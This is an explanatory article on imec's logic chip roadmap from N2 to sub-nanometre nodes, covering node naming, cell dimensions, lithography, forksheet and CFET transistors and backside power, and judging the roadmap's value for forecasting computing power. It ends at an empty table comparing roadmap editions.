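# imec's logic technology roadmap and its use in forecasting computing power

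## What imec's roadmap is and how to read it

Imec is a non-profit research centre for chip technology in Leuven, Belgium. It publishes a roadmap for logic chips, which process data rather than store it and include processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators. The roadmap is a single slide showing a row of future manufacturing generations, each with a year, a transistor design, a few dimensions and the printing equipment that imec thinks chipmakers will need. Patrick Vandenameele, who became imec's chief executive in April 2026, presented a new edition the following month at ITF World, imec's technology forum. It runs from 2026 to about 2041, according to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), a beginner's guide from the newsletter Always Be Curious.

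The industry calls a manufacturing generation a node. Today's most advanced node is N2, for "2 nanometres" (a nanometre, nm, is a billionth of a metre). imec names later nodes in angstroms, or tenths of a nanometre, so A14 stands for 1.4 nm and A7 for 0.7 nm. The size in each name is about 0.7 times the previous one (2, 1.4, 1 and 0.7 nm). This factor comes from the classic form of Moore's law, in which transistor dimensions shrink to 0.7 times their size every two years. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about a half, twice as many transistors then fit into the same area. The names still follow this rule, although actual dimensions stopped doing so years ago.

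imec's public roadmap reaches 15 years ahead, which makes it tempting to use for forecasting computing power. Whether it is suitable for that depends first on who draws it up and what its dates and figures mean.

### Who draws it up, and with what authority

Imec employs or hosts more than 6,500 people. Its operating income in 2025 was €1,216.9 million, according to imec's *Annual and sustainability report 2025*. Of this, €846.3 million, or 69.5%, was turnover from sources other than public funding. Grants and subsidies came to €317 million, including €145 million from the government of Flanders.

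Most of imec's revenue comes from joint research. Companies pay to join programmes on technology that is too far from the market to compete over, and they share the costs, risks and results. TSMC, Samsung and Intel, the leading makers of advanced logic chips, all take part, so direct competitors work together in imec's cleanrooms. Equipment and materials suppliers often contribute tools and expertise instead of cash. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced chip-printing machines, has run a joint laboratory with imec in Veldhoven since 2024. Some partners also post engineers to Leuven permanently.

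This work starts long before production. Horiguchi and Tokei, two research directors at imec, wrote in about 2020 that imec had worked since 2015 on the nanosheet transistor, the design that N2 uses. TSMC planned to bring out N2 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*. That is a lead of about ten years, though Samsung had shipped a similar transistor earlier, in small volumes. Equipment makers, materials companies and developers of chip-design software need early notice of what they will be asked to support, as Cadence, one of those software developers, has explained.

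The partners also shape the plan. In its annual report, imec states that its regular meetings with chipmakers, suppliers and designers define "the imec roadmap and offering". Vandenameele said in a 2025 interview published by imec that, over the years, partners began to entrust imec with drawing up roadmaps ahead of the industry's needs. The roadmap therefore draws on some inside knowledge, since its contributors include people who will have to build the chips.

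They have agreed on what to research, but none of them has promised to manufacture anything on the dates shown. Imec does not present the roadmap as such a promise either, and in 2023 it headed the slide "Potential roadmap extension". The chipmakers' own plans already depart from it. The roadmap and Intel's plans both introduce ASML's next generation of printing machines at A14, but TSMC's plans do not. By late November 2026, no company had announced a production schedule for the CFET, a stacked transistor on which the later nodes depend, according to *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技.

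The roadmap also calls for some caution because imec makes its money from research on the nodes it lists, and so has a reason to show progress continuing. That doesn't make the roadmap wrong, but it is a poor source of early warning that progress will stop.

### What the year beside a node means

Press reports interpret the years on imec's roadmap in two ways. In June 2026, Mujtaba wrote in *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won’t Arrive Till 2034* that a node's year marks the end of its development, and explicitly said that it does not mark production. The same month, Anton Shilov, in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, treated it as the year when chipmakers could put the node into production.

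Imec's 2023 description of the roadmap doesn't define the year given for each node. It does say that the nodes will keep "an introductory pace of two to two-and-a-half years", and a node's introduction normally means its arrival in factories. The table that Mujtaba printed also suggests that the years refer to production. It dates N3 to 2023, when TSMC ramped up production of its first N3 process; development must have ended earlier. If the years for past nodes are production years, the years for future nodes probably are too.

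The year imec gives for a node is best read as the earliest start of production at a leading chipmaker, not the year chips become plentiful. The roadmap gives 2028 for A14. TSMC expects to begin high-volume manufacturing of its own A14 late that year, so Tom's Hardware places the ramp in 2029. A forecaster counting chips rather than first wafers should add at least a year to imec's date.

imec's roadmap is easy to confuse with two other kinds of roadmap. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems comes from expert committees under the IEEE, the engineers' professional association. It continues an older industry roadmap, whose 2015 edition suggested that shrinking transistors would no longer be worthwhile by 2021, according to Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016). Foundries, the companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs, publish production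 plans for their own processes. These plans do state what a company intends to sell and when. Samsung, for example, has moved its 1.4 nm node to 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry updates process roadmap to move 1.4nm node to 2029*.

### Transistors and standard cells

A transistor is a switch. Current flows through a channel between two terminals, from the source to the drain, and the voltage on a third terminal, the gate, turns the current on or off. Logic chips use two types. An n-type transistor switches on when the gate voltage is high, and a p-type transistor switches on when it is low. Designers wire them in complementary pairs, so one is off whenever the other is on and almost no current flows while the circuit is idle. The simplest such pair is an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. This technology is called CMOS, short for complementary metal–oxide–semiconductor.

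The shape of the channel has changed as transistors have shrunk, because a gate that touches only the top of a very short channel can't shut off the current properly. In a FinFET, which reached the market in 2012, the channel is a thin upright fin and the gate wraps around three of its sides. In the nanosheet design used at N2, the channel is a stack of flat sheets, with the gate on all four sides of each sheet. In a CFET, the n-type and p-type transistors sit one above the other.

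Chip designers usually build with standard cells instead of placing transistors one at a time. Each cell, such as an inverter or another logic gate, is a ready-made block of a few transistors that performs a small function. The cells in a set normally have the same height, so they line up in rows, but their widths vary with their function.

Two distances largely determine the size of a cell. The transistor gates run across the row as parallel lines, and the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines is called the contacted poly pitch, or CPP ("poly" is short for polysilicon, the material gates were once made of). A cell's width is a number of these pitches. The wires lie above the transistors in as many as 15 layers, with the finest at the bottom. The metal pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires in the densest layer. Engineers measure a cell's height in tracks,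 the number of these wires that fit across it, so a 6-track (6T) cell has room for six.

Chipmakers can make a cell smaller either by reducing the pitches, which means printing finer lines, or by redesigning the cell to need fewer tracks. At an unchanged metal pitch, going from six tracks to five reduces the cell's area by a sixth.

### The N2 entry, worked through

For N2, imec's 2026 roadmap has a CPP of 48 nm, a metal pitch of 22 nm and cells of six tracks. The height follows:

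6 × 22 nm = 132 nm

Multiplying the height by the CPP gives the cell footprint, a common stand-in for the density of logic:

132 nm × 48 nm = 6,336 nm²

This is the area of a strip one gate pitch wide, with room for one gate line and the n-type and p-type transistors it controls. It is not the area of any particular cell; a cell three pitches wide, for example, would take up 3 × 6,336 = 19,008 nm². The footprint is useful for comparing nodes because if it halves, about twice as much logic fits into a square millimetre, provided that cells stay the same number of pitches wide and designers can pack them as tightly as before.

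The smallest dimension in the entry is the metal pitch, which at 22 nm is eleven times the 2 nm in the node's name. Mujtaba gives 24 to 26 nm for the pitch, from another imec slide, but 22 nm fits the cell height. Chips do contain films about 2 nm thick, such as the barrier layer that Horiguchi and Tokei describe around copper wires, but the node isn't named after them.

Comparing the 7 nm node with N2 shows how far node names have departed from physical dimensions. Horiguchi and Tokei reported that the 7 nm chips of about 2020 had 6-track cells, a CPP of 57 nm and a metal pitch of 40 nm. Their cells were therefore 6 × 40 = 240 nm high, with a footprint of 240 × 57 = 13,680 nm². If "7" and "2" were lengths, the footprint should have shrunk by a factor of (7/2)², or about 12, between the two nodes, but it shrank by a factor of only 2.2. Extrapolating computing power from node names will therefore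 greatly overestimate it.

Imec's figures also describe a typical process of their generation, which no company has to match. Intel's counterpart to N2, 18A, has a CPP of 50 nm and cells 160 nm high in the dense version or 190 nm in the fast one, according to Tom's Hardware. Those dimensions give footprints of 8,000 and 9,500 nm², which are 26% and 50% larger than imec's. But TSMC's N3 already has a CPP of 45 nm, tighter than the 48 nm that imec gives for N2, the next node. The roadmap's dimensions are better evidence of how much density changes from one node to the next than of the density of any chip on sale.

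### Printing the pattern

The metal pitch matters for a second reason: it decides which machines a chipmaker needs. Lithography is the step that projects the pattern of a chip onto a silicon wafer with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and how fine a line they can print depends on that wavelength and on the numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect:

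smallest line width = k × wavelength / NA

The factor k stands for everything else about the process. With k at about 0.32, an aperture of 0.33 gives the 13 nm that Always Be Curious quotes for ASML's standard EUV machines, and an aperture of 0.55 gives the 8 nm it quotes for the newer "High-NA" machines. The roadmap also includes a possible successor, "Hyper-NA", with an aperture of 0.75, for which the same formula gives just under 6 nm.

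A line needs a gap beside it, so the smallest pitch a machine can print is twice its smallest line width, or 26 nm for the standard machine and 16 nm for High-NA. The wiring of N2 has a pitch of 22 nm, which falls between the two, so chipmakers using a standard machine have to split the pattern and print the layer in more than one pass. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* says the extra passes create more chances for defects, reduce the number of working chips per wafer and lengthen production times. A High-NA machine could print some of these layers in a single pass again, and in *Logic CMOS scaling* imec hopes this will save money and time.

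New lithography has often arrived late, and the nodes that rely on it can't enter production until the machines are ready. Standard EUV entered volume production only at the 5 nm node. Luc Van den hove, Vandenameele's predecessor, said in imec's *20 year roadmap tearing down walls* that getting there "was much harder than originally expected" and took much longer.

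## 2019 to 2024: the plan for nanosheets, forksheets and stacked transistors

In December 2019 Julien Ryckaert, a programme director at imec, said imec expected FinFETs to be followed by nanosheets, then forksheets, then CFETs. Editions of the roadmap up to 2023 changed dates and dimensions but kept this order. Ryckaert judged progress against the traditional node, which halved a transistor's area, cut its power by 40% and its cost by 35%, and made it 15% faster. Finer printing alone could no longer achieve this, so much of the plan consists of removing tracks from the standard cell.

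### From fins to sheets

A shorter cell has room for fewer of the fins that carry a FinFET's current. According to a February 2022 imec article, 7.5-track cells have three fins per transistor, 6-track cells have two and 5-track cells would have one. Removing a fin reduces the current, which slows the circuit. Chipmakers compensated by making the remaining fins taller, but even a taller fin can't carry enough current on its own. The three-sided gate also loses control of the channel as the channel gets shorter.

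Ryckaert suggests picturing the nanosheet transistor as a fin laid on its side and sliced into several horizontal sheets. Current flows through all the sheets at once, so the stack carries more current than one fin in the same floor area, and the all-round gate controls it better. Designers can also choose the width of the sheets. Wide sheets carry more current, while narrow ones save area and have less capacitance, so less charge has to move each time the transistor switches. Nanosheets and buried power rails (described below) together make 5-track cells possible.

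To make the sheets, a chipmaker grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium and etches them into narrow ridges. The chipmaker then hollows out the ends of the silicon-germanium layers and fills the cavities with an insulator to separate the gate from the source and drain. Imec calls this the most complex part of the process. A later etch removes the remaining silicon-germanium, leaving the silicon sheets suspended, and the gate material fills the gaps between them. Most of the other steps resemble those for FinFETs, and Ryckaert expected only limited extra complexity.

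### The forksheet and its open side

The next obstacle is the gap between the n-type and p-type transistors in a cell, which can take up 40% to 50% of the available space in FinFET cells. The two types need different gate metals, so a mask has to cover one type while the chipmaker works on the other, and the gap has to leave room for the mask's edge.

The forksheet puts a thin insulating wall between the n-type and p-type sheets, which touch it on opposite sides. The mask can then end on top of the wall, so the two transistors can sit much closer together. Imec proposed the design for memory cells in 2017 and for logic in 2019. In test devices from 2021, the gap between the n-type and p-type sheets was 17 nm.

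Ryckaert reported simulations of the forksheet for imec's 2 nm node, with a CPP of 42 nm and a metal pitch of 16 nm. The simulated forksheet ran 10% faster than a nanosheet transistor at the same power, or used 24% less power at the same speed. Designers could also use the freed space to reduce the cell from 5 tracks to 4.3, which Ryckaert said would save 20% of the area. The reduction in tracks alone would save only 14% (4.3 / 5 = 0.86). A 20% saving corresponds to removing a whole track, and by 2022 imec was describing the forksheet as a way to get from five tracks to four. Manufacturing forksheets takes only a few more steps than manufacturing nanosheets.

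The drawback is that the wall covers one side of each sheet, so the gate reaches only three sides, as in a FinFET. To test how much this matters, imec built forksheets and nanosheets on the same wafer, with gates 20 nm long, and measured how much the gate voltage has to change to alter the current tenfold. A smaller change means the gate controls the current better. The forksheets needed 66 to 68 millivolts, about the same as the nanosheets.

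That was reassuring for 20 nm gates, but control becomes harder as gates get shorter. In June 2025, imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* listed the three-sided gate among the concerns about the original forksheet. The wall was also a concern because it had to be only 8 to 10 nm thick and still survive all the etching that followed. In about 90% of cases, n-type and p-type transistors share a gate, which the wall obstructed. Imec has since moved the wall to the edge of the cell.

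Chipmakers had shown less interest in the forksheet than imec had. At imec's forum in May 2023, Intel presented a slide that went straight from nanosheets to the CFET, though the slide was not very detailed (Tom's Hardware, *Intel Shows New Stacked CFET Transistor Design At ITF World*). *IEDM 2023* (Jones, 2024), a report on a chip conference, described the same sequence in the plans of both Intel and TSMC.

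### Stacking the two transistors

Below five tracks, wiring becomes the main problem, because a smaller cell has about as many terminals to connect but fewer tracks to connect them with. In a CFET the gap between the two transistors is vertical, so it no longer adds to the height of the cell (its extent across the row), and the cell gains a second level of local wiring. In early assessments, a 4-track CFET cell with fins matched the speed and power of an ordinary 5-track FinFET cell in 25% less area. Ryckaert thought a CFET with nanosheets might eventually fit into three tracks.

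Chipmakers can stack transistors in two ways. In the sequential method, they finish the bottom transistor, bond a fresh layer of silicon on top and make the second transistor in that layer. Each transistor is fairly simple to make, and the two can use different channel materials. But the upper one has to be made at about 500°C to protect the lower one, although some of the steps normally need about 900°C. The bonding layer also adds capacitance, and Jones reported that the method costs more.

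In the monolithic method, the chipmaker makes both transistors from a single stack of layers, more than twice as tall as a nanosheet stack. It has to etch very deep, narrow shapes, grow the source and drain of the bottom transistor, insulate them and then grow those of the top one. Imec and its partners concentrated on this method because it is the closest to nanosheet production, but imec's *CFET to complete the nanosheet family in the logic technology roadmap* said in June 2023 that the work was in "the early stages of pathfinding".

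Stacking only partly solves the wiring problem. According to Jones, a 4-track cell needs additional layers of local wiring. A 3-track cell may also need a vertical connection beside the transistors, which would use up some of the space saved.

### Power from the back of the wafer

Chips have traditionally received power from the same side as their signals. The current enters at the top of the wiring and passes through increasingly narrow wires to reach the transistors. Narrower wires have more resistance, so the voltage falls along the way. Designers allow for a 10% loss between the voltage regulator and the transistors, and in November 2022 imec reported that this limit was becoming difficult to meet. Power wires also took up at least 20% of the wiring space, and the two power rails along the edges of each cell made the cell taller.

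Imec's solution has two parts. The first is to bury the power rails in the silicon below the transistors, which frees tracks in the lowest wiring layer and allows cells to shrink from six tracks to five. The second is to move the rest of the power network to the back of the wafer, where the wires can be wider, and connect it to the buried rails with tiny vertical metal plugs. This leaves the wiring on the front for signals.

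Arm, the processor designer, simulated both steps on one of its processors. Buried rails alone reduced the voltage loss by a factor of about 1.7, and combining them with backside power reduced it by a factor of 7.

This design requires a longer and more delicate manufacturing process. The rails go in before the transistors, so they must be made of a metal that withstands high temperatures, such as tungsten or ruthenium. After finishing the front, the chipmaker turns the wafer over, bonds it to a second wafer and thins it from the back until only a few hundred nanometres of silicon remain. The plugs must then line up with the rails to within 10 nm, even though bonding distorts the wafer. Thin silicon also spreads heat less well, but in imec's preliminary models the metal on the back largely made up for this. In a trial with FinFETs, the transistors worked as well as before if they received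 a final heat treatment.

Backside power suits the CFET particularly well because the lower transistor can connect to the back and the upper one to the front. Jones reported that the combination could use 20% to 40% less power than nanosheets.

### Atomically thin channels

The CFET reduces the height of cells, but their width still depends on the CPP, which can't shrink much unless the gates become shorter. A short gate controls a thin channel better than a thick one, because no part of a thin channel is far from the gate. This is why imec put "2D" materials, crystals such as tungsten disulphide that form sheets a single molecular layer thick, at the end of its roadmap. *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node* (2026) uses simulations to compare silicon sheets 4.5 nm thick with a layer of molybdenum disulphide about 0.7 nm thick.

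These materials were a long way from production. In *Innovations to Enable Future Logic Scaling*, an undated set of imec slides from 2021 or later, Samavedam called for significant improvements in how easily charge moves through them, the resistance where metal meets the channel, and the insulating layer under the gate. By July 2022 imec had made first versions of transistors from these materials on 300 mm production equipment.

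### The 2022 edition

Imec presented a version of this plan with dates in May 2022. Wennink (2022) reproduced the slide in an ASML investor presentation, *Megatrends, wafer demand and capacity plans to support future growth*. The table below shows the slide's entries from N3 onwards, with the cell height calculated from the other figures.

| Node | Year | Transistor | Metal pitch (nm) | Tracks | Cell height (nm) |
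|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | 2022 | FinFET | 22 | 6 | 132 |
| N2 | 2024 | nanosheet | 21 | 6 | 126 |
| A14 | 2026 | nanosheet | 18 | 5 | 90 |
| A10 | 2028 | forksheet | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| A7 | 2030 | forksheet | 14–16 | 5 | 70–80 |
| A5 | 2032 | CFET | 12–16 | 4 | 48–64 |
| A3 | 2034 | CFET | 12–16 | under 4 | under 64 |
| A2 | 2036 | CFET with 2D channel | 12–16 | under 4 | under 64 |

In this edition the forksheet probably serves to preserve speed as the cells get smaller. It does not save a track, since the A14 nanosheet already has five. On the slide, the metal pitch falls from 40 nm in 2018 to 16 nm in 2028, but then by a quarter at most over the following eight years. From A5 onwards the roadmap therefore relies heavily on the CFET to make cells shorter, and a delay to the CFET would hold back density more than a delay to the forksheet.

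Imec had also become more cautious about dimensions. Ryckaert's simulated 2 nm cell was 80 nm high, with five tracks at a pitch of 16 nm. In the 2022 edition, cells of that height do not appear until A10, two nodes later. The metal pitch planned for the 2 nm node grew from 16 nm in Ryckaert's simulation to 18–21 nm in imec's December 2020 roadmap, which van den Brink (2021) reproduced for ASML's investors in *Technology Strategy to Drive Moore's Law into Next Decade*. By May 2022 it was 21 nm. A density forecast based on the 2019 figures would have been too high even if N2 had arrived on time.

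The dates were also optimistic. According to Pete Singer of Semiconductor Digest, Van den hove spoke in July 2022 of eight to ten more generations over about 20 years, or one every two to two and a half years. The May slide has a new node every two years, the faster end of that range. At the slower end, counting from N2 in 2024, A2 would arrive in 2039 instead of 2036. Van den hove also expected High-NA EUV to go from first machine to mass production in three years, although standard EUV had taken about ten.

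### Four walls and the demand for compute

Van den hove presented the roadmap as a response to four "walls". The scaling wall is the growing difficulty of printing smaller features. The memory wall arises because processors can calculate faster than memory can supply them with data. The power wall is the difficulty of getting enough current into a chip and the heat back out. This problem has become worse because supply voltages have stayed at about 0.7 volts or more. The cost wall is the rising expense of designing and manufacturing more complex chips. In February 2023 imec added a fifth wall, sustainability, for the emissions, water and electricity involved in making chips.

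Smaller transistors directly address only the first of these. imec proposed stacking memory on top of logic to address the memory wall, and using backside power and better cooling to address the power wall. The May 2022 slide has no cost figures, which is a serious gap for anyone estimating how much computing power a given budget will buy.

Imec justified the plan partly by the needs of AI. McLellan (2022) reported in *ITF USA*, an account of Van den hove's July talk, that AI's need for compute had doubled every two years until about 2010 and every six months since. In February 2023 imec applied the six-month figure to computing in general and to the future, expecting the need "to double every six months from now on", but gave no source. Samavedam's slides show a doubling every 3.4 months, credited to OpenAI.

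Over two years, doubling every six months multiplies the need by 16, while doubling every 3.4 months multiplies it by more than 130. Moore's law would provide a factor of two over the same period. Tom's Hardware concluded in its report on the May 2022 edition that even a continued doubling of transistor counts could not keep up. imec used the six-month figure to argue for more research. The figure describes demand and does not forecast what the chips on the roadmap will deliver.

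### 2023: the date of the CFET, and CMOS 2.0

Press reports of the May 2023 edition are unreliable on when the CFET arrives. Tom's Hardware put it at A5 in one paragraph and at A10 (2028) in another. The 2022 slide has it at A5 (2032). The article also has forksheets lasting through A7, which fits a CFET at A5 much better than one at A10, so the 2028 date is probably a mistake.

But imec's researchers also gave earlier dates. In June 2023 they expected the CFET "towards the end of the decade", and that December Naoto Horiguchi of imec told Jones that it might come at A10 or A7, which the 2022 edition places in 2028 and 2030. Imec's expectations in 2023 thus ranged over three nodes and four years. By 2025 it had settled on A7 as the earliest node for mass production of the CFET.

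The main addition in 2023 was CMOS 2.0, a proposal to divide a chip into stacked layers. A processor's parts normally sit side by side on one piece of silicon and are all made with the same technology, even those that gain little from a new node. These include the input and output circuits and, increasingly, the cache (fast memory that keeps data close to the processor). Tom's Hardware described a version in which each level of cache has its own layer, made on an older, cheaper node.

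imec's *The downside of a general-purpose technology platform*, an article by Ryckaert from July 2024, goes further and divides the logic itself. Most transistors only have to signal to their neighbours, so they should be small. Others drive long wires across the chip and have to be powerful. Ryckaert would put the small ones in a dense layer, with CFETs and the finest printing available, and the powerful ones in a separate layer. Power delivery and clock signals could move to the back.

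If chips develop in this way, the node name will apply only to the dense layer, so multiplying that layer's density by the chip's area will no longer give a sensible transistor count.

The proposal depends on connecting the layers closely enough that they work like a single chip. In December 2023 imec demonstrated bonded wafers with connections 400 nm apart. That spacing is comparable to that of the coarse wires at the top of a chip, but about 19 times the metal pitch planned for N2. Finer divisions would need connections through the back of the wafer, or transistors built directly on top of one another. Design software could not yet handle such a split, and Ryckaert asked software developers and chip designers to help decide where to divide the chip.

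## 2025 and 2026: later dates and redesigned transistors

By June 2025 imec had concluded that chipmakers could not mass-produce CFETs before the A7 node. Side-by-side transistors therefore had to remain in use through A10, where imec wanted cells 90 nm high, down from 115 nm at A14. Ordinary nanosheets would lose speed in cells that short. Imec had designed the forksheet to prevent this, but the original version looked hard to manufacture. Imec researchers presented a new version at VLSI 2025, a chip technology conference.

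### A forksheet with its wall at the edge

The "outer wall" forksheet moves the insulating wall from the middle of the cell to the boundary between two cells, where it separates transistors of the same type. Neighbouring cells share the wall, so it can be about 15 nm thick instead of 8 to 10 nm without making the cells taller. The gate that an n-type and a p-type transistor usually share also no longer has to pass over the wall, which added capacitance in the old design.

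The chipmaker also makes the wall much later, after growing the source and drain. The wall is then not exposed to most of the etching that could thin the wall in the old design, so ordinary silicon dioxide is tough enough for it.

Making the wall late also preserves the strain that speeds up p-type transistors. Chipmakers create this strain by adding germanium to the source and drain. Germanium atoms are larger than silicon atoms, so they squeeze the channel, and charge moves through it more easily. This works well in FinFETs, where the source and drain grow on a continuous silicon crystal. In nanosheets and the original forksheet, defects form as the source and drain grow, and these defects release the strain. The new process keeps a spine of silicon in place until the wall is built, which gives the source and drain a crystal template to grow on. Imec estimates that transistors without the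 strain lose 33% of their drive current, the current they deliver when switched on.

The thicker wall also helps with chipmakers' concern that the gate covers only three sides of each sheet. Etching 5 nm off the wall lets the gate reach partway around the fourth side, which raised the drive current by about 25% in imec's simulations.

Imec had built working examples of the original forksheet, but its case for the new one relied on simulations. A simulated cell of SRAM (the memory used for cache) took up 22% less area at A10 than at A14, partly because the gates were closer together. Imec also simulated a ring oscillator, a loop of inverters whose frequency shows how fast the transistors switch. If all the designs had full strain, the circuit at A10 needed the outer wall forksheet just to match the frequencies of N2 and A14. The forksheet would therefore mostly preserve speed as cells shrink,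 although imec hopes it will increase speed because the older designs are unlikely to achieve full strain.

The Tom's Hardware article *Imec's next-gen high-speed chip transistor addresses manufacturing concerns* warned that the new design might sacrifice some density. Imec said both versions could reach a cell height of 90 nm. But a year later, its roadmap listed a cell height of 98 nm at A10, 9% taller, though the forksheet may not be the reason.

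### Building a CFET

Imec still favours the monolithic CFET, shaped from one tall stack, over the sequential one, in which the chipmaker patterns the two transistors separately. Imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, from September 2026, explains that the sequential method requires the chipmaker to do some critical steps twice and to turn the wafer over twice. The two turns distort the wafer and make it harder to line up connections on the back with transistors on the front. Until alignment improves, imec expects the monolithic method to reach factories first.

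Most of the test results so far are for monolithic devices. In 2024 imec showed working CFETs with gates 18 nm long and 60 nm apart, according to eeNews Europe's *Imec shows working CFET devices for next generation 0.7nm chip designs*. That spacing is wider than N2's 48 nm and the 42 nm planned for A7. The devices proved that the two stacked transistors work as a pair, but not at the density that would justify building them.

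The lower transistor was especially hard to connect. In the first devices, its contacts ran from the front of the wafer past the upper transistor. When imec formed them from the back instead, the share of upper transistors that survived manufacturing rose from 11% to 79%. Flaherty (2024), in *Imec shows double row CFET standard cell for A7 process node*, reported that imec built a working CFET in December 2024 with a direct contact from the back to the lower transistor. The layers lined up to within 3 nm.

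The lower transistors still performed poorly. Their source and drain grew from both the channel and the silicon wafer underneath, so they varied in size and took up space that the metal contact needed. In June 2026 imec presented a process that first puts an insulating layer beneath the source and drain, so that they grow only from the channel. The resistance of the path into the transistor fell from 1,753 to 378 ohm-micrometres, and the drive current increased fivefold. The share of lower transistors that worked rose from 45% to 85%. This is good progress for a research line, but almost all of the billions of transistors in a processor have to work.

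Chips also need transistors that switch on at different voltages, because some circuits have to be fast and others save power. There is little room between nanosheets to vary the gate metal, so chipmakers add atoms such as lanthanum to the gate's insulation. The usual method needs more heat than a CFET can tolerate. Imec's lower-temperature method shifted the switching voltage by only about 30 millivolts, and the researchers could test it only on the upper, n-type transistors.

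### Making the CFET last for several nodes

Chipmakers are reluctant to buy new equipment for a transistor that may last only one node, so imec has tried to show that the CFET can shrink from A7 through A5 to A3.

For A7 it proposes a "double-row" cell, in which two rows of stacked transistors share a wall of wiring that connects top to bottom. In the design study that Flaherty describes, one such connection for every 3.7 transistors was enough. Sharing the wall reduced the cell height from 4 to 3.5 tracks and made SRAM cells 15% smaller than in a single-row CFET and more than 40% smaller than in SRAM made from A14 nanosheets.

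This layout made a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, 24 nm (12.5%) shorter, which implies a drop from 192 to 168 nm. If this is the height of both rows together, each row is 84 nm high, close to the 80 nm listed for A7 in imec's May 2026 roadmap. But the roadmap lists 4.5 tracks at A7 instead of 3.5, presumably because its wires are finer. Heights in nanometres are therefore safer than track counts for comparing imec's publications.

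imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*, from February 2026, describes what the later nodes would need. The researchers simulated a ring oscillator of 15 inverters in smaller and smaller cells, and looked for ways to maintain its frequency without letting the power used per unit of area rise too far. This gets harder because shorter cells have narrower sheets, which carry less current.

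At A7, reducing the capacitance around the gate was enough to match N2. A5 also needed the outer wall forksheet, this time inside the CFET. A3 needed a further improvement, which imec got by choosing the orientation of the silicon crystal. N-type and p-type transistors conduct best in different orientations, and the best combination raised the drive current by up to 20%.

To make such a device, imec grows the layers for the upper and lower transistors on separate wafers, bonds them together and then continues with the monolithic process. The bonding layer stays in place to insulate the two transistors from each other. Imec has made working CFETs this way, with a different crystal orientation in each transistor and a contact from the back.

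In the study, imec aimed to keep circuits at about the speed of N2 through A3, around 2038. On this plan, almost all the extra computing power comes from fitting more transistors into each chip rather than running them faster.

### Heat

More transistors in the same area also produce more heat, and the way they receive power can make that heat harder to remove. Imec's 2026 roadmap allows nanosheet chips to take power from the front or the back, but according to Tom's Hardware, it seems to require backside power for CFETs.

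Imec's early models of backside power suggested that metal on the back of the chip would largely compensate for the thinner silicon. But Tom's Hardware expects stacked transistors to be harder to cool and local hotspots to get worse. Imec is considering a heat-conducting material for the insulation under the CFET. If that isn't enough, chips may have to run more slowly to stay cool, losing some of the benefit of denser cells.

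### Transistors with 2D channels

The roadmap's last step, replacing silicon channels with materials a single molecular layer thick, has come closer to normal manufacturing. In June 2026 imec, ASML and TSMC presented n-type transistors made with molybdenum disulphide and p-type ones made with tungsten disulphide or tungsten diselenide. They built the transistors on 300 mm wafers, the size chip factories use, with a CPP of 50 nm, according to Semiconductor Today's *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route* (2026). James (2026) reported in *Post-silicon era gets closer* that an EUV machine printed the 28 nm-long gates and that 94% of the devices worked.

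Imec had made 2D transistors on production equipment by 2022, so the advance is making both types at a realistic spacing. The new transistors are still larger than the silicon ones they are meant to replace, with a slightly wider CPP than N2 and gates 10 nm longer than those in imec's 2024 CFETs. 2D channels first appear in the May 2026 roadmap at A2, in about 2041, so these materials matter little to forecasts for the next ten years.

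### The May 2026 edition in numbers

The table shows the cell dimensions in the May 2026 edition, as reported by Tom's Hardware, with the footprint calculated from them.

| Node | Year | Tracks | Cell height (nm) | CPP (nm) | Footprint (nm²) | Reduction from previous node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 6 | 132 | 48 | 6,336 | – |
| A14 | 2028 | 5.5 | 115 | 45 | 5,175 | 18% |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 5.5 | 98 | 42 | 4,116 | 20% |
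| A7 | 2033 | 4.5 | 80 | 42 | 3,360 | 18% |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 4 | 64 | 42 | 2,688 | 20% |
| A3 | 2038 | 3 | 50 | 39 | 1,950 | 27% |

A traditional node halved the area, but none of these comes close to that. From N2 to A3, the footprint shrinks by a factor of 3.2, mostly because the cell height shrinks by a factor of 2.6. The CPP shrinks by a factor of only 1.2 and doesn't change between A10 and A5. If cells stayed 132 nm high, A3 would have a footprint of 132 × 39 = 5,148 nm², barely smaller than A14's.

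Dividing the cell height by the number of tracks gives each entry's implied wire spacing. It falls from 22 nm at N2 to about 21 nm at A14 and 18 nm at A10, and stays at 18 nm for A7. The reduction in cell height at A7 therefore comes entirely from removing one track.

Press reports often give the CFET a much larger density gain than the roadmap does. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap* said it would double density immediately, and Mujtaba gave a gain of 1.6 to 1.8 times over nanosheets. In the May edition, the step from A10 to A7 fits only 1.22 times as much logic into the same area. Mujtaba's range could be right if the comparison is with an early nanosheet node, since the gain from N2 to A7 is 1.9 times. Adding a doubling for the CFET on top of the roadmap's dimensions would be a mistake.

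The roadmap also covers the interposer, the piece of silicon that connects the processor and memory in an AI accelerator. Always Be Curious argues that these accelerators now spend much of their time waiting for data. In the May edition, interposers gradually gain their own cache, optical connections and voltage regulators. Their memory density rises from about 40 megabits per square millimetre at N2 to 300 at A2, which is 3.75 gigabytes per square centimetre. (Always Be Curious gives 37 megabytes, which is the amount per square millimetre.) Cache bandwidth grows from 0.01 terabytes per second per square millimetre at A14 to 2 at A2, a factor of 200. These targets are distant, but if even part of the increase is achieved, AI chips could improve by more than their logic density suggests.

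### Three editions, three paces

Imec changed the dates in its roadmap twice in less than a year. For the June 2025 edition, the table combines dates from PC Gamer with dates posted by benb, a member of the SemiWiki chip forum. Years in brackets are calculated from that edition's regular two-year steps.

| Node | June 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
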